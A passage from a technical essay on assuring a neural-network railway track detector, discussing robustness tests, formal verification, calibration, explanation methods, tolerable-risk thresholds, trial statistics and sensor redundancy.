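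Training on simulated disturbances is the usual remedy. For their tram system, Valach and Gruber tried three levels of alteration: none, light and heavy. The heavy level combined shifts, rotations, colour changes and blur with artificial rain, fog, snow, sun flare and camera noise. An image had a 12.3% chance of staying unaltered at the light level and 6.1% at the heavy level. Training this way is sensible, but it can make the test less reliable. If the developers use the same fog program for training and for VR3.2, the detector may have learned to cope only with that program's fog. They should test it with a different simulator and with whatever real fog images they have.

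### Searching for unknown weaknesses

Schnitzer and colleagues call the separate search for unknown weaknesses (G3.3) "counterfactual analysis". They use the term for any search for new conditions that make the detector perform worse, whereas in machine learning a counterfactual example is usually an input changed just enough to change the output.

Willers and colleagues mention search-based testing, in which software varies the conditions to find those where the network does badly. They also advise looking at cases that the network got right with high uncertainty, since it may have been right by luck. Testers can also paste objects into pictures. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monkey was labelled a "person" after someone added a guitar to the image. Pictures from other railways are useful too, and the benchmark by Bätz and colleagues includes annotated scenes from stations,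 cities, faster suburban lines and the countryside.

Suppose the developers use software to recolour parts of the scene and find that the mask disappears when the rails are paler than the gravel. This could happen in practice, because some railways paint rails white in summer to keep them cool, but nobody had thought to list pale rails in the ODD.

The requirement for this goal is weaker than the search itself. VR3.3 says that the detector must reach a set score on the data set from the counterfactual analysis:

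$$\mathrm{PI}(D_{\mathrm{cf}}) \ge v_{3.3}$$

The result depends on which images go into $D_{\mathrm{cf}}$. Suppose the software tries 10,000 altered images, and the detector scores 0.90 on 9,950 of them and 0.20 on the other 50. The detector's mean score is about 0.90 if the developers keep every image, which meets the requirement, but 0.20 if they keep only the failures, which does not. A less thorough search that finds no failures makes the requirement easiest to meet, because no low scores reduce the mean.

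The team would do better to set requirements for the search. It could fix in advance how many images the software tries and which properties it varies, then find a cause for every failure. After a repair, the developers would test the detector on new examples with the same cause, such as photographs of real white rails, and run the search again. The requirement would be met if the final search found nothing below the limit. Even this wouldn't establish G3.3 as worded, because a search can't rule out failures it didn't find.

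### What developers can now prove

A test covers one image at a time, but a formal proof can cover infinitely many. Researchers call a prediction "certified" if they have proved that it stays the same under every change to the input up to a stated size.

Verification tools try to do this by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network could produce, and splitting the problem into cases where the ranges are too wide. Researchers compare these tools every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that the organisers set, including these:

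| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The turn advice has certain properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Classifiers of indoor scenes (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | The label survives a tiny movement of the camera |
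| VGG16, a classifier of ordinary photographs | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all of the 150,528 values |

These are the sizes of the networks that people entered, and a tool could run out of time before reaching an answer. The aircraft networks are the closest to what a safety engineer would want. They have only five inputs, so a proof can cover whole ranges of flight situations. For image networks, a proof usually covers only images very close to one test picture, so each test picture needs its own proof.

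The tools can also be wrong. The competition deducted 150 points for an incorrect answer and gave 10 for a correct one. One set of problems consisted entirely of false claims whose counterexamples were hard to find, so a tool that "proved" any of them probably had a bug. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore needs evidence about the software that produced the proof.

Another approach is to design the network so that a proof is easy. If a network $f$ satisfies

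$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$, its output can change at most $K$ times as much as its input. The smallest such $K$ is called its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the network decides between track and background by whether a score is above or below zero. If the score is 0.3 and $K$ is 1, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the decision. In an ordinary network, each layer may enlarge changes, and multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole. Ten layers that could each double a change give $K$ = 1,024, and the guarantee shrinks to 0.0003. Researchers avoid this by using layers that can't enlarge a change.

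*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from being larger. It scales the design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet by updating the parameters in a way that keeps the layers from enlarging changes in their input. For changes of size 1, it improves the share of images with a correct and certified label by up to 8%, so size is no longer the main obstacle for such classifiers.

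The track detector has to classify every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author is partly based at the French railway company SNCF, extended the method to this task. On street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the extended method guaranteed that on average at least 81.8% of pixels would stay correct under any change of size 0.1, and it took about 0.1 seconds per image. The rival method, randomized smoothing, runs a network many times on noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. It reached 83.1% in one setting, on 100 images, but took about a minute per image.

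The guarantee covers much less than it seems to. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. A colour image of this resolution has about 3.1 million values. If they run from 0 to 1 in the usual 255 steps, brightening the whole image by one step is a change of about 7, or 70 times the guaranteed size. Fog, dusk and wet lenses cause changes far outside the guarantee. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that alters each value by half the full range is also far outside it, with a change of about 43.

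The main remaining threat is an attacker who makes tiny changes to the image data inside the train's computer. Willers and colleagues thought such attacks could probably be neglected for vehicles, because the attacker would need access to that data. The guarantee can also be too weak to use. Massena and colleagues tested a network that outlines polyps in medical images, a task with two classes, like the track detector's. They could guarantee only that a change of size 0.1 would make the network miss at most 61% of the polyp area. They acknowledge that their calculation is pessimistic, so the real worst case is probably better, but a safety case can't use a better figure until it has been proved.

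Proofs about physical changes look more promising for railways. The MetaRoom problems deal with camera movement. In another problem, a second network slants handwritten digits, and the tools must show that a classifier reads every slanted digit correctly. Such a proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so the developers would still have to show that these are realistic. For now, the tests for VR3.2 are much better evidence about fog and droplets than any proof.

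### Calibrated confidence

Mistakes are less dangerous if the detector indicates that it may be wrong, because the train could then slow down or give more weight to another sensor. This requires calibrated confidence values, so that, for example, about 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

To measure this, developers sort predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

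$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ the total, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ the average confidence. The following invented figures are for 1,000 pixels:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
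| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04. If the requirement allows at most 0.03, the detector fails.

Willers and colleagues warn that the number of bins strongly influences the result. Suppose the top bin consists of 250 predictions with a confidence of 0.98, of which 86% are correct, and 250 with a confidence of 0.92, of which 94% are correct. Splitting the bin between these two groups raises the error from 0.04 to 0.05. The largest gap in any bin, known as the maximum calibration error, rises from 0.05 to 0.12, and it occurs among the predictions that the train would rely on most. The requirement should therefore fix the bins in advance and limit the largest gap as well as the average.

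Easy pixels can also hide poor calibration on hard ones. If 98% of pixels show sky and fields with a gap of 0.001 between confidence and accuracy, and 2% show distant rails with a gap of 0.30, the ECE is only 0.007. A perfectly calibrated detector can also be useless. If 20% of pixels show track, a detector that calls every pixel background with a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of zero but never finds track. The developers should measure calibration on pixels near the track and keep the requirements on mIoU. They could also limit the error that matters most, such as how often pixels that the detector confidently calls background are really track.

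The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, one of the methods that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Before the network turns its class scores into confidence values, all the scores are divided by one number, the temperature, which developers choose using images that the network did not train on. In the example, a temperature of 1.34 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.90, 0.75 to about 0.69, and 0.55 to about 0.54. The ECE falls from 0.04 to about 0.004. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the mask doesn't change.

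### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar images

Temperature scaling corrects a detector's average overconfidence on the images that the developers used to choose the temperature. In fog, the detector may become much less accurate while its confidence scores hardly fall, so the same correction would be too small.

The way a network calculates confidence adds to the problem. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which make the class scores a patchwork of linear functions. Far enough from the training data in a given direction, usually only one of these functions applies, and the difference between the class scores grows in proportion to the distance. Willers and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, who showed that confidence can become arbitrarily high this way. If an image this far out has a confidence of 0.95, one twice as far out may get 0.997. Dividing the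 scores by 1.34 lowers this only to 0.988.

The detector also has to divide its confidence among a fixed set of classes. Abrecht and colleagues point out that this assumes a closed world. The track detector has only the classes "track" and "background", so when snow covers the rails, it cannot indicate that the input is unfamiliar. Separate software is meant to help by detecting such input.

Other ways of estimating uncertainty run the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, or average several separately trained networks. If the answers disagree, the detector is uncertain. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested such methods on increasingly distorted images. All of them became less reliable as the distortion grew, and good calibration on normal images was a poor guide to calibration on distorted ones. Averaging separate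 networks generally held up best, but networks trained on the same images can all be confidently wrong about the same white rails.

The calibration requirement should therefore set a limit for every condition in the ODD, as VR3.2 does. Suppose the detector has an ECE of 0.004 in clear weather and 0.15 in fog. The train may use the confidence values in clear weather, but in fog it should slow down whatever the values are.

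### Explanations as evidence

Developers often can't tell why a network made a mistake. Abrecht and colleagues note that this largely limits evaluation to statistical tests of a black box. Such tests can show how often the detector fails in fog, but not whether it has learned to find rails or gravel.

Opacity also makes it difficult to follow standards for ordinary software, which require engineers to trace requirements to code and check that the tests exercise all of it. Thomas and Conrad point out that a single random image can exercise most of a network's code, so checking this is nearly meaningless. For tracing, they propose specifying the behaviour for each micro-ODD and using explanation methods to identify the parts of the network that contribute to it. They present this as an idea to develop. Its weakness is that knowing which neurons are active in a micro-ODD, such as bridges, doesn't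 show that they do the right thing there.

The most common explanation method is a heat map, which colours the areas of an image that most influenced the output. If the map for the track detector is brightest on the gravel, the developers may suspect that the detector relies on gravel, and they can check this by testing it on concrete track. The test result goes into the safety case, and the heat map only explains why they ran the test. The neuron activation patterns in VR2.2 provide more direct evidence, because that requirement sets a numerical limit.

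Willers and colleagues caution that developers would have to show that explanation methods are trustworthy, and some methods have failed a basic test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers. This destroys what a network has learned, so its heat maps should change completely. With some methods they did, but with others, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed and mostly reproduced the edges in the image. Rails are among the clearest edges in a railway image, so such a map could easily mislead an engineer into thinking that the detector relies on the rails, even if it had learned nothing.

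In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on misleading clues planted in the images. The explanation methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which clue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes wrongly indicated that a network relied on a clue. This is a problem for G3.3, where the aim is to find weaknesses that nobody knows about.

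A team that wants to use an explanation method as evidence could repeat this experiment on its own detector. It could train ten versions with a planted fault, such as a small mark on every training image with double track, and ten without. Engineers who don't know which versions have the fault would then examine the explanations. The team might require them to identify at least nine of the ten faulty versions and wrongly flag at most one of the others. Passing this test would show only that the method helps engineers find faults like the planted ones.

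Changing the suspected cause is often simpler and more convincing than interpreting a heat map. If the developers replace gravel with concrete in 500 images and the masks stay the same, they have direct evidence that the detector doesn't depend on gravel in those scenes. The edited images have to be realistic.

### When one remedy makes another problem worse

Suppose the developers deal with the failure on wet lenses by adding artificial droplets to half the training images. They then repeat all six tests, with these invented results:

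| Disturbance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Low light | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Droplets on the lens | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Fog | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Partly hidden track | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Geometric change | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The detector now passes on droplets but fails in fog. The mean is still 0.83, so it would not reveal the change. If the developers had repeated only the droplet test, which the detector had failed before, they would have put a detector into service that no longer met the requirement for fog.

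In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that training with random noise or adversarial examples made networks more robust to noise, which changes fine detail, but less robust to fog and low contrast, which affect large areas of an image. A railway that hardened its detector against attacks could therefore make it worse in ordinary bad weather. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant also involves a trade-off with accuracy, and Massena and colleagues note that guarantees against larger changes require more robust but less accurate networks.

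Remedies that don't require retraining can have side effects too. Temperature scaling leaves the mask unchanged, but it affects every rule that uses a confidence value. If a monitor requires confidence above 0.8, predictions that used to score between 0.80 and about 0.86 will now fall below the limit and may set off alarms. Averaging five networks improves the confidence values, but if they run one after another and each takes 0.1 seconds, the answer arrives 0.4 seconds later. At 120 km/h, the train travels another 13 m in that time.

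Before making a change, the team should list which requirements it could affect. Retraining the network means repeating all its tests, as it does after drift, and the tests now include calibration in each condition. An air nozzle for the lens would need its own evidence, for example that it works in frost, but the network's test results would remain valid. This is a strong reason to prefer a remedy outside the network when one is available.

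Sometimes no version of the detector will pass every test. The developers could then keep the original version and fit the nozzle, or use the retrained one and keep the train out of fog. The mean score doesn't help them choose, since it is the same for both versions. The choice depends on how often the line has fog, how reliably the nozzle works, and what the train's other sensors can still detect in each condition.

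## Setting thresholds and judging how much evidence is enough

Whether a version of the track detector passed the tests against fog, droplets and noise depended as much on the chosen limit as on the measurements. The limit was 0.80. At 0.75, the retrained detector would have passed every test, and at 0.90 neither version would have passed any.

In LAISC, a team of experts chooses the thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues ask the experts to consider how likely and how severe each condition is, and list threshold selection as future work. They also warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, because the component's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear.

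### Comparison with people and expert judgement

A team can calculate a threshold from a tolerable accident rate, compare the detector with a human driver or an existing system, or rely on documented expert judgement.

Comparison is the easiest approach to explain to the public, but there isn't a good system to compare with. Thomas and Conrad point out that existing driverless metros run on protected tracks. The performance of human train drivers is hard to quantify. A simple assumption that drivers make one error per 1,000 hours would set a comparatively demanding target, but Thomas and Conrad cite a study that found drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

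*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) collects measurements of how far away drivers notice things on the track. The median distance for noticing a person was 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. A train that starts braking from 120 km/h at 240 m, at the 0.8 m/s² assumed earlier, is still travelling at about 97 km/h when it reaches the person. A detector that only matched the driver would therefore fail to prevent many deaths.

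The public may not accept that. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths.

Many requirements can't be set without expert judgement, but the experts can test that judgement. Suppose they propose an mIoU of 0.85 in fog. They could damage good masks, a little more each time, and run the obstacle software on scenes where they know the position of each person. If the software starts to misplace people once the mIoU falls below 0.82, the proposed limit leaves a small margin. (These figures are invented, as are those for the train below unless a source is named.) The experts should record their reasons and objections before anyone measures the detector, because otherwise the limit is likely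 to end up just below the detector's score.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a limit per encounter

The calculation starts with the whole train. According to Tagiew, the European design targets allow a probability of at most 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour (one accident in ten million hours) for an accident that kills one person, and 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for one that kills several.

The train can only miss a person who is there, so the team also needs the rate of encounters. Let an encounter be a person on the track whom the train could avoid hitting if it braked in time. If every missed encounter ends in a death, the limit on the probability of a miss is

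$$p_{\text{miss}} \le \frac{\lambda_{\text{tol}}}{\lambda_{\text{enc}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerable rate of accidents and $\lambda_{\text{enc}}$ the rate of encounters. Suppose the train has one encounter in 2,000 hours of running. The limit is then 10<sup>-7</sup> × 2,000, or 2 misses in 10,000 encounters.

This limit covers everything that could cause a miss, including obstacle software that doesn't recognise a person on a correctly marked track. If the team gives half of it to the track detector, the detector is allowed to cause a miss in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. The team chooses how to split the limit when designing the system. The rail consultancy Acmena illustrates the simplest method, dividing a tolerable rate of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour for a signalling system equally among 70 units. Equal shares make less sense for a train that combines a neural network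 with a well-understood brake controller.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a more detailed version for cars. For each dangerous situation, they multiply its frequency, the probability that the perception system fails dangerously in it, and the probability that the failure leads to a crash, then add up the results. A team can set the last factor to 1, as in the calculation above, to avoid estimating it, but this makes the result stricter than necessary.

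The result depends heavily on the rate of encounters. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* uses the same tolerable rate for a freight train, but assumes an obstacle or degraded camera input every 12 hours. That gives a limit of about 1.2 in a million for the whole system, roughly 170 times stricter than the limit above. The safe.trAIn project's target of a 1% probability of failure on demand would fit a tolerable rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> only if the train had no more than one encounter every 100,000 hours. A hundredfold error in estimating how often people are on the line could outweigh a tenfold improvement in the detector that took years to achieve. Records of trespassing and near misses on the actual line are therefore an important part of the evidence.

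### Why mIoU does not convert into a miss rate

A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters can't be translated into a minimum mIoU. Suppose two detectors are tested on one image from each of 10,000 encounters. The first trims 5% of the area off the edge of every mask, and the obstacle software still places every person correctly. The second marks the track perfectly in 9,500 images and finds nothing in the other 500. Both have an mIoU of 0.95, but the second misses 500 people where the limit allows one.

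Even an mIoU of 0.9999 wouldn't be enough. At that score, at most one mask in 10,000 could be completely empty, but a person standing in the distance may be on a stretch of track that covers less than 1% of the mask, and missing that stretch would barely lower the score. Tagiew warns that IoU "could mislead" the development of a perception system, partly because it is measured on the flat camera image.

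An encounter also lasts for many frames. Suppose the detector loses the relevant stretch of track in 10% of frames, and the train misses a person only if this happens in ten consecutive frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 1 in 10 billion. If they all had the same cause, such as rails painted white, it could be as high as 10%. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction for a car that misjudges the position of oncoming traffic. They think errors caused by rain can reasonably be treated as independent, but a reflective car body causes the same error repeatedly. They therefore require a separate formula for each condition to link errors in single frames to dangerous sequences.

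The detector needs a requirement based on encounters. The developers could replay or simulate a train approaching a person and count a failure if the software hasn't recognized that the person is on the track by the time the train has to brake. Tagiew proposes such a metric, the distance by which the system has detected a chosen percentage of obstacles. For the train, the requirement might be detecting 99.99% of obstacles by 700 m. Tagiew plots this distance against the number of false alarms per hour, because a system that always reported an obstacle would never miss one. The developers can keep the mIoU limits to compare versions and find conditions in which the detector performs poorly.

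### How many failure-free trials are enough

If a detector misses a proportion $p$ of encounters, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound, which for large $n$ is about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A detector that only just met the limit would pass all of them by luck 5% of the time.

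If there is one failure, the team needs about 47,000 trials to support the same limit. The team may want to plan for that from the start, because even a good detector can fail a trial by chance. The last column of the table is for a detector that misses only 1 in 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the allowed rate.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better detector passes |
|---|---|---|
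| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row in advance. If it runs 30,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,000, it gives the detector a second chance to pass. A detector exactly at the limit would pass this combined test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers retrain the network to remove the failure, they have to restart the count from zero.

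The formula that Salay and colleagues give for the upper bound doesn't work here. They add a margin to the measured failure rate $m$:

$$m + z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

where $z$ depends on the level of confidence. They consider this approximation valid for more than 30 samples. But if there are no failures, $m$ is zero and so is the margin, so 31 clean trials would seem to prove that the detector never fails. The correct 95% bound after 31 clean trials is about 9%.

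A train that has one encounter every 2,000 hours would have to run for 60 million hours to collect 30,000 real encounters. Car makers have the same problem. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, calculate that New York's taxis drove about 134 million miles for each crash that killed or seriously injured someone. By the rule of three, a driverless taxi would have to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse. *SceML* (2021) puts the distance needed for a comparison with human drivers at almost 8 billion kilometres. A series of articles from the University of York adds that developers would have to repeat such tests after every change to the system.

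Developers therefore rely on staged and simulated encounters, so the statistical bound applies to those. It applies to real encounters only if the simulation is realistic and the mix of encounters matches the mix on the line. Bloomfield and Rushby list the conditions for a valid test of this kind: the team must draw the trials at random from the conditions of actual use and correctly judge what counts as a failure, and the future must resemble the past.

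The usual test scenarios don't meet the condition of random selection, because engineers choose them to be difficult. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that even 100% coverage of such scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown. Counting the faults found doesn't measure that risk either. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could fix hundreds of such faults and hardly make the system safer.

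Deliberately chosen scenarios can still contribute to an estimate if the team weights each kind by how often it occurs on the line, as it would to correct for label shift. Any error in those frequencies will carry over into the estimate.

### Correlated frames

The developers may be tempted to reach 30,000 by counting video frames. Suppose they have 300 sequences of 100 frames each, all without an error. Frames from the same sequence show nearly the same scene, so the second frame adds little to the first. Statisticians express this as a correlation $\rho$ between frames in the same sequence, and estimate the equivalent number of independent frames as

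$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of frames and $m$ the number in each sequence. With $\rho$ = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth 30,000/50.5, or about 594 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 3/594, or 0.5%, which is 50 times higher than the 0.01% the developers hoped to show.

A faster camera would barely help. With ten times as many frames per sequence and the same correlation, the developers would have 300,000 frames, equivalent to about 599 independent ones. They need more sequences, preferably from different days and places, since two sequences of the same level crossing on the same morning aren't independent either.

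The correlation between errors, $\rho$, is also hard to know, because a test without errors provides no data for estimating it. The developers could substitute the correlation between the IoU of neighbouring frames, but outright failures may cluster more strongly than small changes in the score. The cautious choice is $\rho$ = 1, which counts each sequence once and gives a bound of 1%. This also fits the requirement better, because the limit is for encounters and a sequence normally contains only one.

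### Many requirements at once

A complete LAISC table may contain dozens of requirements, and small doubts about each one can add up to a large doubt about the whole table. Suppose the team is 95% confident that each of 40 requirements holds. If the doubts were independent, the probability that all 40 hold would be 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%.

To keep the total doubt to 5%, the team can divide that 5% equally among the 40 requirements. Each requirement then has to hold with 99.875% confidence. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works however the doubts depend on each other. Assuming independence would lower the figure only to 99.872%. For a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000, the number of failure-free trials needed for each requirement rises from 30,000 to about 67,000.

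If the team only wants a rule that seldom accepts a bad detector, 95% confidence for each test is enough, because a detector that violates a requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it and must pass the other tests too. The team needs the correction if it claims in the safety case that all 40 upper bounds are correct, or if it treats the 95% as a degree of belief and combines the beliefs.

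A long list of strict tests can reject even a good detector. If each of the 40 requirements demanded 30,000 trials without a failure, the detector in the last column of the table, which is ten times better than required, would pass them all only about once in 160,000 attempts. It makes more sense to test one overall miss rate on a realistic mix of conditions, and to use the separate tests to look for conditions that are much worse than the rest.

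Many rows of the table involve no sampling. For example, a labelling guideline either exists or doesn't, and repeated trials can't give a confidence level for the claim that it is good.

### Redundant sensors and shared causes of failure

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is very demanding for a single camera and network. Suppose the train also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and software that finds the track in the lidar data. If a miss occurs only when both the camera and lidar channels fail, and they fail independently, each may fail in 1% of encounters, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The team then needs only about 300 failure-free trials for each channel.

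*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* takes this idea much further. It assumes that one channel misses 4% of obstacles. Two independent channels form a module that misses 0.04², or 0.16%. Three independent modules would all miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.0016³. At two encounters a day, this gives 3.4 × 10<sup>-10</sup> dangerous failures per hour, far below the tolerable 10<sup>-7</sup>. (The paper puts the rate for a single module at about 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, though its own inputs give 1.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. Either is too high.)

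This result assumes that the six channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of a channel's misses have a cause that makes all six miss. All six would then miss the obstacle in 0.04% of encounters, which gives 3.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> failures per hour. That is 330 times the tolerable rate and nearly 100,000 times the calculated one. To stay within the tolerable rate, shared causes could account for no more than about 1 in 33,000 of a channel's misses.

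The paper names bad weather as a shared cause, and argues that at least one channel will detect that its images are blank or full of noise and stop the train. That may work in dense fog, but lighter fog may hide a person at 500 m while the cameras still show the first 200 m clearly, and the image may look normal.

The paper proposes to show that the remaining failures are independent by identifying the pixels that each channel relied on and testing whether the two sets are statistically related. I don't find this convincing. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss someone in dark clothes. Two good channels should also both rely on the pixels that show the person, so the test might reject them for working correctly.

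The calculation is also wrong if the same conditions make both channels miss more people, even if no single cause disables both. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 0.1% of people in clear weather and 9.1% in fog, and fog makes up 10% of encounters. Each channel misses 1% overall, as required. But even if their errors in fog are independent, they both miss the same person in about 0.08% of encounters, eight times the limit.

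The direct way to check whether the two channels fail independently is to run both on the same encounters and count the people both miss. But showing that this happens in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters takes 30,000 trials again. The reduction to 300 trials depended entirely on assuming independence, and 300 trials are far too few to test that assumption. Independence is more plausible if the sensors work on different physical principles, or if the software comes from separate teams with separate training data, but neither establishes how often both channels miss the same person.

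Redundancy also increases false alarms. The six-channel system stops the train if any channel reports an obstacle, so it has roughly six times as many false alarms as a single channel if the channels' false alarms are independent. Tagiew notes that drivers often can't interrupt emergency braking once it has started, and that such stops cause delays and damage vehicles.

More safeguards don't always make a system safer. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of a train detecting signals in a shunting yard, with 500 runs for each combination of safeguards. A "safety shield" ignored signals reported where the map showed none, and a second program checked the detections independently. Each safeguard reduced false detections on its own, but using both gave worse results than using the shield alone. A team therefore has to test the combination it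 intends to install.

### Putting a number on confidence in an argument

Testing alone can't show that a failure rate is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that after $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is only about 50%. They propose combining the tests with prior confidence that the system contains no faults, which engineers get from examining its design. If that confidence is 95%, then after $n$ failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next $10n$ hours is under 4%, even in the worst case.

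This method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't require a full description of the engineers' prior beliefs, but it does require their 95% confidence that the system has no faults. If they are only 50% confident, the worst-case chance of a failure rises to about 40%. For the track detector, that confidence should be close to zero, because the developers already know that it makes mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand machine learning well enough to justify high confidence. They prefer to place simpler, conventionally engineered safeguards around it, and the method suits those safeguards much better.

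Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building up confidence in stages. A new system with few vehicles may need to run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, and with strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of tests could support that. The first year's operation then provides evidence for the second. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has criticised such schemes when they rest on testing and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users face a greater risk, but argue that this is acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. Neural networks pose a further problem, because once a network is retrained, its earlier operation no longer supports confidence in it.

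Other methods try to calculate confidence in the whole argument. Experts assign a number to each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning, and a formula combines these into a confidence in the top goal. Some use ordinary probabilities, while others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an expert assign, for instance, 80% to a claim and 5% to its opposite, leaving 15% undecided. Thomas and Conrad favour managing uncertainty explicitly, and cite work by Burton and Herd and by Idmessaoud and colleagues on how to quantify it.

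If an argument needs ten independent premises and the experts are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the conclusion is about 60%. If the team deletes five of the premises from the diagram, the figure rises to 77%, although the train is no safer. A concern that nobody thought of has the same effect as a deleted premise, so a team that overlooks concerns gets a higher figure. The inputs are also mostly opinions, and a result such as 96.3% can make them look like measurements.

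Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals of this kind in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible result, and seldom an experiment or a historical study. They also showed that the techniques can give implausible results, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider it an open statistical question how to combine operational tests with other evidence in a principled way when a system needs to be highly reliable.

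These objections rule out a pass mark such as "at least 95% confidence in the top goal", but the numbers can still help a team decide what to work on. The developers might find that raising their confidence in the label inspection from 90% to 99% hardly changes the result, while a small doubt about the simulated fog changes it a lot. They would then do better to spend the next month filming real fog than checking more labels.

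## Assembling the safety case and challenging it

The developers of the track detector now have a table of requirements, with test results and reviewed documents to go with it. A safety case also needs the reasoning that leads from this evidence to the claim that the detector is acceptably safe. Written out, the argument from a list of concerns runs as follows:

1. Every hazardous output of the detector has its source in at least one listed concern.
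2. The developers have reduced each listed concern to its limit.
3. With every concern at its limit, the remaining errors add up to a tolerable risk.
4. Therefore, the detector is acceptably safe.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But nearly all the evidence in the table supports only premise 2.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 fails if the list is incomplete, and nobody can show that it is complete. Even a complete list of AI safety concerns wouldn't make the premise true, because a network can also produce a bad mask for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a faulty memory chip might change one of its parameters. Schnitzer and colleagues designed LAISC for systematic problems, which come from how people built the system, not random faults, which engineers describe with probabilities. The developers can repair the premise by restricting it to cases where the hardware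 and code work correctly, and covering hardware and code faults with a conventional argument.

The premise also covers only hazardous outputs, but a train can be dangerous even when every output is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, in which each component meets its requirements but the components interact in a way nobody anticipated. This happened in the earlier junction example, where the obstacle software misread a correct mask because it assumed the wrong route.

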